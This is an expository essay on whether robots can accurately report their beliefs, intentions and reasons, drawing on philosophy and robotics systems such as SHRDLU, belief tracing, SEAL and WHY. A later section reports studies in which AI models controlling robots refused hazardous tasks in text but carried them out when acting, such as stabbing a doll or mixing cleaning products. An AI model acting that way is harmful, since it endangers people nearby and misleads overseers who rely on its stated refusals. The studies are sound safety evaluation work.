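A robot like this could have a good reason to say something close to Moore's absurd sentence. Suppose its language model receives new camera images showing the mug on the table, while an older planner that controls the arm still lists the mug as being in the cupboard. The robot could then give a true and helpful warning by saying, "The mug is on the table, but my arm is still set to look in the cupboard." This isn't absurd, because the first half reflects the language model's information and the second half reflects the planner's.

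Builders can avoid the conflict by having both parts read the same record of where things are. If they can't, the robot could state its source, for example "my log has the mug in the cupboard". The language model could also watch the arm and infer what information is guiding it. *How we know our own minds* (Carruthers, 2009) argues that people learn about their own attitudes in a similar way, by interpreting themselves as they interpret others.

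Inferring a robot's beliefs from its movements can also be misleading. If most of a VLA's training recordings showed mugs on tables, the arm might reach for the table even when it is empty. An observer would naturally conclude that the robot believed the mug was there, but the movement would only reflect a tendency learned in training.

### What a robot needs to know about itself

McCarthy also considered what a robot would need to know about itself to work in the everyday world. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), he defined a program's consciousness of self as having certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes and state of mind. He wrote that some programs had parts of this self-knowledge, but none yet had all of it.

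McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, a review of a book by the physicist Roger Penrose, lists many of these facts. A robot should be able to observe:

- the position of its body and the state of its power supply
- its goals and intentions, and which goals it can currently achieve
- a journal of its past beliefs, observations and actions
- how it arrived at its current beliefs, and why it doesn't believe something
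- whether it knows a particular fact, such as someone's phone number

The last item is hard because the robot may have to show that it doesn't know the number. It can show that it knows the number by finding it in memory or deriving it from other facts. But McCarthy's robot reasons in mathematical logic, so to conclude that it doesn't know the number, it has to prove that the number doesn't follow from what it knows. Contradictory facts imply every statement, so such a proof would also show that the robot's facts are consistent. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent theory containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

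McCarthy gets around this by proving something weaker, that if the robot's facts are consistent, the statement doesn't follow from them. Suppose the robot knows the layout of the kitchen but nothing that bears on where the mug is. Any arrangement of the kitchen that fits its facts would still fit them if the mug were moved to the table or to the cupboard. So if the facts are consistent, they don't determine where the mug is. McCarthy expected robots to reach such conclusions often, and then to look for the information elsewhere.

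A robot also can't conclude that something didn't happen just because it has no record of it. In Schubert's example, a robot tells its owner that there were no phone calls. To know this, the robot must find no call in its memory and also know that it was switched on and near the phone the whole time, that it would have heard a ring, and that it remembers such events for at least several days. Likewise, having no record of anyone moving the mug is good evidence that the mug is still in the cupboard only if the robot would have noticed someone moving it.

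McCarthy (2004), in *Notes on Self-Awareness*, gives the general form of this kind of self-knowledge: "If X happens, I will be aware of Y." For example, if a robot knows that it will notice when its battery runs low, and it hasn't noticed anything, it can conclude that the battery is fine. It also needs to know that it can't conclude this if the sensor is broken.

### Tracing a belief to its source

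Some robots that reason with explicit symbols can explain how they arrived at a belief. *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (Mota and Sridharan, 2020) describes such a system for Baxter, a robot that rearranges objects on a table. The robot's knowledge consists of observations, a record of its actions, and rules such as "an object below another object cannot be picked up". Its logic language can mark a statement as true, false or unknown.

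When someone asks why the robot believes something, it goes through four steps:

1. It finds every rule whose conclusion matches the belief.
2. It checks whether its current beliefs satisfy the conditions of each rule.
3. For each rule that passes, it adds a branch to a tree and records the beliefs that satisfied the conditions.
4. It repeats the process for each of those beliefs until no further rule applies.

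Suppose the robot believes that a box is unstable and someone asks why. Under one of its rules, any object with a small base is unstable, so the robot checks why it believes that the box has a small base. Under a second rule, a big object resting on a small one has a small base. The robot has information that the box is big and the can below it is small, and no further rule applies. It answers that the box is unstable because the can is below it, the can is small and the box is big.

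A missing rule can leave the robot unable to explain a belief. In one simulated scene, the robot moved a green can to the table, put a white block on top of it, and then placed a pitcher on a red block. Someone asked why it hadn't picked up the green can near the end. It answered that the white block was on the can. To explain this belief, it needed a rule that putting one object on another causes the first to be on the second. After learning this rule from experience, it answered that it had put the block there itself.

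Mota and Sridharan tested the system on 400 questions about 20 real arrangements of objects, with and without some of the rules the robot had learned. Precision is the share of facts in the robot's answers that belonged there, and recall is the share of facts it should have included that it did include.

| Question | Precision, without → with learned rules | Recall, without → with learned rules |
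|---|---|---|
| What was your plan? | 74.9% → 100% | 63.3% → 100% |
| Why did you do that? | 72.2% → 94.0% | 65.0% → 94.0% |
| Why didn't you do something else? | 100% → 95.9% | 68.9% → 100% |
| Why did you believe that? | 95.7% → 100% | 95.7% → 100% |

Belief questions depended least on the learned rules, probably because many beliefs came straight from an observation. Results were similar for another 400 questions about simulated scenes, where both scores for belief questions also rose to 100%.

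These scores show that the robot cited the right entries in its own knowledge, but those entries could be wrong. The robot misjudged about 15% of spatial relations, such as which object was on top. If it mistakenly recorded a block as below a can, it would say it believed this because it had observed the block there. The explanation would be faithful, but the belief would be false. The system also stores highly probable observations as certain, so the robot can say where a belief came from but not how uncertain the observation was. It understands only a limited vocabulary and answers from templates.

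### Working out which belief the question is about

A question about a past belief or action can be ambiguous too, because the robot may have handled several similar objects at different times. In *Answer me this*, Mota and Sridharan extended the system to ask for clarification before it explains itself. In one example, the robot had to put a yellow cylinder on a green cube, and moved a red cube and a yellow cube to the table along the way. Someone then asked why it had put "the cube" on the table.

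The two cubes were similar in size, so the robot asked which colour the person meant. The answer, yellow, identified both the cube and the moment the person was asking about. The robot explained that it had needed to put the cylinder on the green cube, which was below the yellow one. When asked why it believed the green cube was below the yellow one, it said it had observed this at the start.

The system chooses questions about the attributes that leave the fewest matching objects and, among those, questions that mention fewer attributes. It breaks remaining ties with a score that combines how much people like to use an attribute and how well the robot detects it. Belief tracing can also narrow the options. When someone asked the robot to put a mug on "the yellow object", it ruled out a yellow duck because its surface was uneven and a yellow cylinder because it had other objects on top. It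 then asked only whether the person meant the yellow block.

In simulated scenes with two to ten possible objects, the system typically needed one question, while a simpler method that chose attributes at random needed at least two. The comparison doesn't show whether the system would do better than a method that chose questions by information gain.

### Beliefs in neural models

Training a VLA adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights. Information about the mug may be spread across many of them and across the network's current activity, so there is no list of beliefs and rules to trace. A language model asked why it believes the mug is in the cupboard can write "because I saw it there", but it generates that sentence in the same way as any other. No step has to find the observation or check that the belief depends on it. Experiments can test whether language models can nevertheless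 detect some of their own internal states.

An external memory can supply part of what is missing, the observation and its time, but the step from that record to the answer still happens inside the network. ObsMem, the memory system that Zhang and colleagues built for their WorldLines benchmark, also records separately how far the robot should rely on each stored fact, using one of four labels. The table applies these labels to the mug, with invented examples of what the robot could say.

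| Label | When it applies | What the robot could say |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | The robot observed the fact itself, and no later event could have changed it | "The mug is in the cupboard." |
| Stale | At least one later event could have changed it, or the robot only heard it from someone | "It was in the cupboard when I last looked." |
| Uncertain | Many later events could have changed it, or a smaller number involving several people | "It may not be in the cupboard any more." |
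| Contradicted | Other evidence conflicts with it | "I had it in the cupboard, but I've just seen it on the table." |

The system checks for contradictions first, then for uncertainty, then for staleness. Its builders set how many events and people make a belief uncertain. The labels aren't probabilities, so they don't give the robot a calibrated confidence in each belief.

On 310 questions about simulated households, ObsMem scored 0.713 out of 1 for answer quality, compared with 0.575 for the next-best memory system. The belief labels contributed only a small part of this lead. On a subset of 62 questions, removing the labels lowered the score from 0.699 to 0.651, while removing the record of object locations lowered it to 0.597. The labels seemed to matter most for facts that stayed hidden until the robot observed them. Removing the labels lowered the score on questions about these facts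 from 0.278 to 0, but there were only six such questions.

The simulation also gave ObsMem the identity of each object and a record of what the robot could see. In a real home, the robot would have to get this information from its own perception. If it doesn't detect that someone has been in the kitchen, it will keep labelling its belief about the mug as fresh. And unless the VLA also uses ObsMem's records, the robot could report a fresh belief that the mug is in the cupboard while its arm reaches toward the table.

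## Reports of intention

When a robot at the sink says "I am going to wash the cup", it could be expressing an intention, because it has decided to wash the cup, or predicting its own behaviour, because the evidence suggests that it will. The sentence can go wrong in different ways in the two cases.

### Intention and prediction

In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) distinguished statements of intention from predictions by how the speaker would justify them. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, gives the example of a student who says, "I am going to fail this exam." A student predicting failure would point to evidence, such as having failed all the earlier exams, while one who intends to fail would give a reason for wanting to, such as annoying their parents.

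A robot with an explicit planner can justify "I am going to wash the cup" by citing its goal of having clean cups. Suppose a language model answers questions while a separate VLA moves the arm. If the language model has only watched the arm, it might justify the same sentence by saying that the arm went to the sink the last 50 times it picked up a cup. That is good evidence, but anyone in the kitchen could have collected it, so the language model is predicting what another system will do, even though it says "I".

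A robot may need to state both an intention and a prediction about the same action. If its gripper is worn, the robot can intend to carry a cup to the sink and also predict that it will probably drop the cup. Intending to do something doesn't require confidence in success. Speaks discusses someone who tries to make ten carbon copies at once and can't tell whether all ten have come out until they check. If all ten have, the person made them intentionally, despite not knowing it at the time. A robot that says only "I am going to carry the cup to the sink" therefore doesn't tell its owner how often it succeeds, which the owner would want to know.

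### The shopping list and the detective

In Anscombe's best-known example, a man goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* reprints the passage. If the shopper has butter on his list but buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd to correct it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. If the detective wrote down butter, the mistake is in his record, and he should change it.

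A shopper's purchases are supposed to match his list, whether he wrote it himself as an expression of intention or his wife gave it to him as an order.

Suppose a robot announces, "I'm going to pick up the left cup," and picks up the right one. Anscombe would call the statement untrue, because the robot didn't do what it said. But Özaltun (2016) explains in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens* that Anscombe thought people can say something untrue without lying or misjudging the facts. Sometimes the mistake is "one of performance", as when a person writes a different word from the one they think they are writing. So the robot's statement can be false even when its movement was a slip.

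The robot could also have said, "I intend to pick up the left cup." This is a report of its current plan, so it can be true even if the arm then goes to the wrong cup, just as a report of a false belief can be true.

### What would show that it was a slip

*Slips, Thoughts and Actions* (Felix, 2015) defines slips as performance errors in which people violate their own governing intention. To call the robot's movement a slip, we have to show that the robot had a plan to take the left cup and that this plan was supposed to direct the arm. The execution log can help if it records the target as well as the movement.

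| What happened | What went wrong | What the log would show |
|---|---|---|
| The plan was to take the left cup, but the arm went to the right one | The movement | The left cup was the target throughout |
| The robot changed its plan after speaking | Nothing, except that it didn't tell anyone | The target changed after the announcement |
| The plan was to take the right cup all along | The announcement | The right cup was already the target when the robot spoke |
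| The robot meant its own left, and the listener was facing it | The wording | The target was the cup on the robot's left, which it took |

In the third case, the announcement might be a lie or an error. Showing that it was a lie would require evidence that the system had the correct target available when it composed the sentence and that misleading the listener would serve one of its goals.

The robot's next action is also evidence of how it treats its announcement. A shopper who notices that he has picked up margarine instead of butter goes back for the butter. If the robot puts the right cup down and picks up the left one without prompting, it is treating the announcement as a standard for its movement. If it keeps the right cup and says, "I picked up the right cup," it is only updating a record, as the detective would.

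Repeating the task can show whether the announcements are connected to the movements. If they were unrelated and the robot chose each cup equally often, they would match in about 10 of 20 trials, and the chance of 19 or more matches would be about one in 50,000. However, a language model that predicted the arm's movements well could also match them 19 times out of 20. To rule that out, researchers have to change the plan and see whether the arm follows the new plan.

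Philosophers disagree about what an intention is, and this affects how to describe the slip. Many consider it a mental state that guides action. Others, inspired by Anscombe, think that intending to do something is already being on the way to doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) raises a problem for the second view. Suppose someone intends to walk home by the shortest route but has already taken a wrong turn. They still seem to intend to take the shortest route, but it is hard to say that they are on the way to doing so. A robot reaching for the wrong cup is in a similar position. If its planner still lists the left cup as the target, the mental-state view can simply say that the guiding state was right and the arm failed to follow it.

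Many VLAs have no such list. If a model outputs only motor commands, engineers can't tell from its log whether the robot planned to take the right cup or took it by mistake. They would have to look for a target in the network's internal activity.

### How current robots announce their next step

Some robots write down their next step before they take it. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, if someone asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London, the reasoning model checks the weather forecast and sends the VLA an instruction to pack the rain jacket. The VLA can break this down into steps of a few seconds, such as picking the jacket up from the wardrobe, and then into small movements, such as closing the gripper. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* presents these written steps as a way for people to inspect the robot's planned actions and predict what it will do next.

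A mismatch at one level need not affect the others. If the note was to move left but the arm moves up, the robot may still pick up the jacket. An owner who wants to know what the robot will do probably cares about the jacket, while an engineer looking for a fault may care about the direction.

The VLA's notes are worded as orders, such as one to pick up a tennis ball "with your left hand". By Anscombe's reasoning, it matters whether the movement is supposed to follow the note, not how the note is worded, since a shopping list has the same relation to the shopping whether it is an order or an intention.

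The reasoning model's position also resembles another of Anscombe's examples, which Özaltun analyses. A man directs the construction of a building purely by giving orders, without seeing it or receiving reports about it. He can say what the building is like, but Özaltun argues that he knows this only if the workers carry out his orders. Unlike the director, a reasoning model that sends an instruction to a VLA can see the result through its cameras. Until it has checked, though, "I've told the arm to pick up the left cup" is a safer statement than "I'm picking up the left cup."

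Other robots say what they intend to do. Lindahl (2026) describes a robotic arm from Carnegie Mellon University that physically assists people. The researchers tested it with residents of a retirement community. An early version announced each motion before making it, so that people could anticipate being touched. A later version also responds to spoken requests. While scratching a resident's arm, it announced that it was slowing down and pressing harder. When the resident asked for a little more pressure, it said it would increase the pressure slightly, then did so.

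A language model connects what the person says to the arm's planned path, so the robot's words and movements come from the same source. The model also ignores casual remarks and asks a question if a complaint is unclear. Jim Wang, who led the research, says that this openness eases people's anxiety and builds trust. That trust makes accuracy more important, because someone told that the arm is about to press lightly won't be ready for it to press hard.

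### Choosing the movement that fits the plan

When a robot's movement doesn't match its stated plan, engineers can try to correct the movement. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) developed a method that does this before the robot acts. They used a VLA that alternates between writing a subtask, such as "pick up the soup", and moving.

The embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap is the mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of the movements that follow it. This differs from the usual sense of "faithfulness", which concerns whether the text reflects the process behind the movement. A robot that wrote "pick up the soup" and picked it up would have no gap under this definition, even if the arm would have done the same without the text.

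On ten familiar tasks, the model trained on the smallest of three datasets wrote a correct plan every time. Most of its failures happened because the arm didn't follow the plan. For example, it grasped the cream cheese instead of the soup. In Anscombe's terms, these were mistakes in performance, like buying something that isn't on the shopping list.

The method, called SEAL, works in three steps each time the VLA writes a new subtask:

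1. The VLA generates ten possible sequences of movements for that subtask. Each continues until the VLA is ready to write again.
2. A simulator works out where each sequence would lead.
3. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, compares images of the start and the simulated end with the written subtask, and judges whether the robot has achieved it. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

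For the two cups, SEAL would discard the sequences that end with the right-hand cup in the gripper and keep one that ends with the left-hand cup. The robot doesn't need further training.

The researchers ran each task 50 times in simulation. The table shows average success rates for models trained on the largest dataset.

| Tasks | VLA without written plans | VLA with written plans | Written plans and SEAL |
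|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85% | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 73% | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 72% | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects in the scene changed | 84% | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera position | 28% | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of learned skills | 16% | 38% | 53% |

SEAL helped most in unfamiliar situations, but it still failed more than half the time with a new background and camera position. Choosing among several movements wasn't enough on its own. Another method picked the movement that a network trained to estimate progress scored highest, and it succeeded in only 16% of the tasks that combined skills in new ways.

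SEAL can choose only from the sequences the VLA proposes. With the smallest training dataset, it didn't help with new combinations (16%, compared with 18% for written plans alone), although that test had only two tasks. If none of the ten sequences would achieve the subtask, the robot could still warn its owner or ask for help before it moves.

The results also depend on very accurate predictions. Wu and colleagues tried out the movements in copies of the same simulator that ran the test, so the predictions were almost exact. In a real kitchen, the robot would need a learned world model or a detailed digital copy of the room, and either could be wrong. GPT-4o also sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was touching an object, especially when something blocked the view.

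The method makes statements of intention more reliable by changing what the robot does. It doesn't check whether the plan is good, so a robot that planned to put a metal bowl in the microwave would be more likely to do it.

### What the robot says it would do

People also ask what a robot would do in situations that haven't come up, and participants in Wachowiak and colleagues' survey considered such questions very important. Suppose a parent asks, "Would you put a knife in the toy basket if someone told you to?" and the robot says no. The robot may be stating a policy it has settled on or predicting what it would do. Either way, the parent will rely on the answer, and the only direct way to check it is for someone to give the instruction and see what the robot does.

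Two studies from October 2026 made this comparison. In both, a general-purpose AI model controlled the robot directly, without a separate VLA, so a difference between its answers and its actions couldn't be due to using one model to talk and another to move the robot.

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on five tasks with a two-armed robot. Four models came from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra), two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5) and one from Google (Gemini 3.8 Flash). One task was to stab a baby doll. The others sounded more ordinary but involved a hidden danger: heating a can of compressed air, putting a screwdriver in a toaster, putting a lithium power bank in water, and pouring two cleaning products into the same cup, where they would react dangerously.

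The researchers presented the tasks as text, in simulation and on a real robot. They counted only refusals on grounds of safety.

| Setting | Models | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Text: a user asks for instructions | 7 | 73% |
| Text: the model is told it controls a robot and asked for its plan | 7 | 84% |
| Simulation: the model writes a control program without seeing images | 7 | 25% |
| Simulation: the model sees images and directs the grippers | 7 | 19% |
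| Simulation: the same, with a list of the objects | 7 | 18% |
| Simulation: the model sees images and sets the joint angles | 7 | 19% |
| Real robot: the model directs the grippers (612 trials) | 6 | 18% |
| Real robot: the model sets the joint angles (252 trials) | 3 | 41% |

The second row is closest to a statement of intention, because there the models described what they would do as a robot. They refused in 84% of cases, but in no more than 25% when they controlled the simulated arms. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request from a user but did not refuse in any of its trials on the real robot.

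The models refused to put the power bank in water in 68 of 70 text samples in which they were told they controlled a robot, but they never refused in simulation when directing the grippers. They had the same list of objects in both cases, so missing information doesn't explain the difference.

The answers in text could also be wrong in the other direction. Both Claude models gave instructions for stabbing the doll every time a user asked, but models refused this task more often than any other when they directed the grippers or set the joint angles.

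Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, ran a smaller test with GPT-6 Astra and a low-cost robot arm. Grover instructed the model to put vitamins in a children's snack bowl, chocolate on a cat's food platter, and a knife in a toy basket. The model attempted the task in all 15 trials and never refused. It succeeded in four, and the other 11 failed because the arm was clumsy.

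Grover then showed the same model the camera images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It answered no and named the danger all 15 times. But it agreed to all 15 harmless instructions, such as putting the knife on a cutting board.

These tests show that the difference exists, but not how large it would be in ordinary use. With 15 trials, the 95% confidence interval for Grover's refusal rate runs from 0% to 20% for the acting robot, and from 80% to 100% for the model when asked. Sun and colleagues ran many more trials, but in simulation they ran only five for each combination of model, task and type of control. They used a single wording for each task and had an AI model label the simulated trials. Models may refuse more often when they suspect a test, so refusals could be even rarer outside the laboratory.

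### Insincere, or never considered?

The models' refusals in text may have been insincere. A model may say it wouldn't put a knife in a toy basket because that is the acceptable answer, without being committed to acting that way. The other possibility is that the model would object if it considered the danger, but doesn't consider it while working out how to move the arm.

The models' written notes mostly support the second reading. Grover examined 464 calls to the model during the robot trials. Grasping came up in 95% of the calls, and the harm came up in three calls. Of 44 cautious sentences, 42 were about the robot's own motion, such as not dragging the blade. Sun and colleagues found no mention of pressure, explosion or flammability in any of 174 trials where a model went along with heating the can, although the same models raised these dangers in text.

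In Grover's test, the model recognised the danger when asked, using a median of 39 reasoning tokens to answer the question from text alone, compared with 35 before its first action. It reasoned about different things in the two cases. The control program prompted it for the next movement towards the user's goal and let it give up only if the goal was impossible, so no step required it to judge whether the goal was acceptable.

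Some trials are harder to explain this way. In three attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly identified the doll and stabbed it anyway, though it had refused in every text sample that included the same list of objects. In 21 trials in which Claude Fable 5.1 directed the grippers, it read the labels on both cleaning products, and in 18 of those it tried to pour them together. Three of Grover's calls mentioned harm, and in each the model returned to the task in the next sentence. In one, it wrote that it had to consider safety and dosage before proceeding, but it proceeded without considering them.

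Even these cases don't show that the refusals were insincere. A model can read a label without working out what happens when the contents mix, and it can raise a concern and then lose track of it. An insincere speaker also has to intend, while speaking, something other than what they say. The text answers and the robot trials were separate runs, so no model promised to refuse and then broke its promise. The refusals are better described as false predictions of what the same model would do in another setting.

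The notes alone aren't conclusive, because a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour. Grover had reasoning summaries for only 49% of the calls, along with the model's shorter notes on its movements. Asking whether the robot would carry out an instruction also hints there may be a reason not to, so the model might notice less danger without that hint.

A more decisive experiment would ask the model the question during the task, just before it moves. If it answered no and stopped, that would support the view that it normally doesn't consider the danger. If it answered no and still reached for the knife, its answer would not be controlling the arm, whether or not it was sincere. Grover proposes a similar check, in which a "no" would stop the robot before its first movement, but tested it only on recorded images. Researchers could also add a general safety reminder to the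 robot's instructions, or allow it to stop because a goal is harmful, and see whether either change is enough to make it stop.

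## Giving reasons for an action

Someone who hears what a robot is about to do may still want to know why. That question can ask for several different things.

### Purpose, cause and justification

*Explainable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai and Nagai, 2021) describes a user who asks a robot for a cold carbonated drink and sees it head for the pantry instead of the fridge. If the user asks why, the robot could say that the user's younger brother drank the cold one that morning. This gives a cause and answers what Daniel Dennett calls the "how come?" question. The robot could also say that it wants the user to have a cold drink to take out later, which gives a purpose and answers "what for?". Some events have only a cause, such as a mug slipping out of a worn gripper.

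A reason can justify an action without being the agent's reason for doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a government minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for introducing it, meaning a reason that favours the action. But a corrupt minister might introduce the tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That is her motivating reason, the one she acts on, and it doesn't justify the tax.

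Other reasons explain an action without favouring it or motivating anyone. For example, the white tiles behind the white mug explain why the robot overlooked it and left it there, but they don't favour leaving it. The coffee in the mug is a normative reason to leave it. The robot had no motivating reason, because it never registered the mug.

### Does a reason have to be a cause?

In 1963, the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the reason someone acts on must also be a cause of the action. Suppose a kitchen robot has two goals, letting out steam and cooling the room, and it opens a window. Both goals justify opening the window, but if only the goal of letting out steam led the robot to act, "to cool the room" isn't why it did so. Justification therefore can't explain which goal the robot acted on. Davidson thought that only a causal explanation could, according to the Internet Encyclopedia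 of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*.

Many philosophers at the time denied that a person's reason for an action is a cause of it. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) recalls one of their main arguments, that knowledge of causes depends on general laws and repeated observation, while people usually know someone's reason without either. Davidson agreed that explaining an action by a reason doesn't require a law, but held that the explanation can still identify a cause, just as someone can know that a stone broke a window without knowing any law about glass.

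Anscombe's followers mainly object that causes alone don't explain an action's purpose. Leiter Reports (2011) quotes the philosopher Frederick Stoutland's summary of Davidson's picture, in which beliefs and desires cause the fingers to move, the fingers cause a switch to flip, and the switch causes a light to go on. But a desire can cause the movement that would satisfy it without the person acting on that desire. In Davidson's own example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. His desire caused the movement, but he didn't let go in order to lose the weight.

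A robot could have a similar accident if working out a plan to put down a mug overloaded its computer and made the gripper open early. Davidson replied that a reason has to cause an action in the right way, but doubted that anyone could say what the right way is. Anscombe's followers instead explain an action by its place in a larger one, as when someone opens a cupboard because they are putting a mug away. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causal view remains dominant. Both sides can accept that "to cool the room" is the wrong answer about the window, because that goal played no part in what the robot did.

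### SHRDLU's chain of reasons

SHRDLU, which Winograd (1971) describes in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, was one of the earliest programs to explain its own actions. A person typed English sentences to the program, which moved toy blocks on a display with a simulated robot hand. In the sample dialogue, the user tells it to stack up both red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. A green pyramid is sitting on one of the red blocks, a small cube, so the program first moves the pyramid out of the way. The user later asks why it picked up the pyramid, and then keeps asking why.

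| What the user asked about | Goal that required it | SHRDLU's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the pyramid | Get rid of the pyramid | "To get rid of it" |
| Getting rid of the pyramid | Clear the top of the red cube | "To clean off the red cube" |
| Clearing the red cube | Put the red cube on a green cube | "To put it on a large green cube" |
| Putting the red cube on the green cube | Build the stack | To stack up the three blocks |
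| Building the stack | None, since it was the user's command | "Because you asked me to" |

SHRDLU has a procedure for each type of goal, and a procedure can call others to achieve smaller goals. These calls form a tree with the user's command at the top. For the more important goals, SHRDLU records the start time, the end time and a reason. The reason is the name of the next recorded goal up the tree or, for a command, a symbol that means "because you asked me to".

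To answer a why-question, SHRDLU finds the record of the event, looks up the goal that was its reason and describes that goal in English, so each further "why?" moves one step up the tree. It answers "How did you do it?" by moving down the tree and listing the smaller goals it achieved along the way. SHRDLU doesn't record every time it picks something up during a larger job, so it uses the record of putting the pyramid somewhere else to infer that it picked the pyramid up.

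SHRDLU's answers have to match its goals, because the procedure that sets each smaller goal is also recorded as the reason for it. Clearing the red cube causes the program to move the pyramid, which meets Davidson's requirement that a reason cause the action it explains. Moving the pyramid is also part of clearing the cube. SHRDLU doesn't make up reasons for events it has no record of. When the user asks why it dropped a block that it never dropped, it replies that it can't explain a non-existent event.

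The method worked so well partly because very little could happen in SHRDLU's world. The program started with the exact position, size, shape and colour of every object, and only its own actions could change anything. Grasping a block meant switching on an imaginary magnet, so nothing slipped. A real robot may drop the pyramid or find that someone has taken it, and a tree of goals doesn't contain the cause of either event. Winograd also had to write the procedures by hand. In a 1991 interview, he said he had worked through the famous dialogue line by line, and that questions outside the dialogue had only some chance of being answered.

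SHRDLU also used stored information to ask clarifying questions. When the user asked how many things were on top of green cubes, the program found two possible meanings and no good basis for choosing between them. It asked whether the user meant directly on the surface or anywhere on top, using paraphrases that Winograd had put in the dictionary entry for "on". The user chose the broader meaning, and SHRDLU answered that there were three. If there had been more meanings, it would have kept asking until one remained.

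### Weighing several reasons

A tree of goals shows what each step was for, but not why the robot chose it over another step that would have served the same goal. *WHY* (Korpan, Epstein and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that explains such choices by a robot finding its way through a building without a map. The robot's controller has small procedures called Advisors, each representing one consideration. Three of them apply fixed rules, such as keeping a minimum distance from walls, and can order or forbid a move. If they don't determine the move, 11 others score each remaining move from 0 to 10, and the robot makes the move with the highest total.

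The table shows the researchers' worked example, with four Advisors and four moves. Greedy favours getting closer to the target, ElbowRoom favours keeping away from obstacles, Convey favours using well-travelled areas, and Explorer favours going somewhere new.

| Advisor | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Relative support for move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.49 |
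| ElbowRoom | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Convey | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 | −0.34 |
| Explorer | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 | −0.78 |
| Total | 5 | 19 | 21 | 22 | |

The robot makes move 4, which is a long step forward. To explain it, WHY calculates how strongly each Advisor prefers that move to the others:

relative support = (score for the move − the Advisor's average score) / standard deviation of its scores

Greedy and ElbowRoom both gave move 4 a score of 10, but ElbowRoom scored moves 2 and 3 almost as high. WHY turns a value above 0.75 into "want" and one above 1.5 into "really want". Values below -0.75 become "don't want", and those below -1.5 become "really don't want". WHY leaves out Advisors whose values are closer to zero. The robot therefore says that it moved forward a lot because it wants to get close to the target, although it doesn't want to go somewhere it has already been.

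The robot uses the same scores to choose a move and to explain it, so it can't cite a consideration that had no part in the decision. It can still leave out one that mattered. Without Greedy, move 3 would have beaten move 4 by 20 points to 12. Without ElbowRoom, the two moves would have tied at 12 points and the robot would have chosen between them at random, but its explanation doesn't mention obstacles.

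Korpan and colleagues also suggest using WHY to explain a different controller's moves, by citing whichever Advisors support each move. Those explanations would only justify the moves, since the Advisors would have had no part in choosing them.

The researchers tested WHY in a simulation of a 60-by-90-metre office floor, where the robot travelled to 230 destinations and made 107,902 decisions. An explanation took about 2.5 milliseconds on average, and the wording was simple enough for an American sixth-grader. They chose the cut-offs between phrases by inspecting thousands of decisions, and had not yet tested the explanations on people.

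WHY can also report how sure the robot is, based on how much the Advisors agree and how clearly they favour the chosen move. By this measure, the robot was highly confident in only 2.4% of the decisions that its Advisors scored, and not confident in 55%. Nobody compared the measure with how often such moves helped the robot reach its target, so it isn't calibrated.

### Why this and not that?

Why-questions often imply a comparison. "Why did you put the blue mug away?" may mean "why not the white one?", "why didn't you wash it?" or "why now?". A contrastive explanation cites a difference between what the robot did and the alternative the person has in mind. If both mugs were by the sink, their location can't explain why the robot chose the blue one.

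When the user names an alternative, WHY compares each Advisor's relative support for the two moves and keeps only differences greater than 1. For example, when a user asks why the robot chose move 4 instead of move 2, WHY finds that Greedy's support is 1.92 higher for move 4 and Explorer's is 2.22 higher for move 2. It ignores the other two Advisors, whose support for the two moves differs by less than 0.5. The robot answers that it thought about move 2 because that move would lead somewhere new, but felt slightly more strongly about move 4 because that move gets closer to the target. If one of the fixed rules had forbidden the alternative, the robot would cite that rule.

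This method needs scores for moves the robot didn't make, because a record of only the chosen move leaves nothing to compare it with. A robot with a planner could also make a second plan that includes the alternative and compare the two plans.

### When to explain, and how much to say

A robot that explained every step would quickly become annoying. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) studied when people want an explanation and what it should contain. A belief-desire-intention robot stores beliefs about its surroundings, goals (desires) and the plans it has adopted to reach those goals (intentions). Each plan has a triggering event, conditions that the robot's beliefs must meet, and a list of steps, which may include smaller plans.

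In the paper's main example, a user asks the robot to load the cups on the table into the dishwasher. The table is closer, but the robot goes to the dishwasher first. The researchers gave 33 people from academic institutions a picture of the kitchen and written descriptions of unexpected actions like this one. Participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each additional point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.93 to 5.62. If half of people want an explanation at one level of surprise, about 77% would want one at the next.

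Participants also rated the usefulness of six types of explanation from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings, with wording invented for the dishwasher example.

| Content | Example | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| The action | "I'm going to the dishwasher." | 1.53 |
| The overall goal | "I'm clearing away the cups." | 1.59 |
| The key circumstances | "The dishwasher is closed, so I'm going to open it first." | 4.38 |
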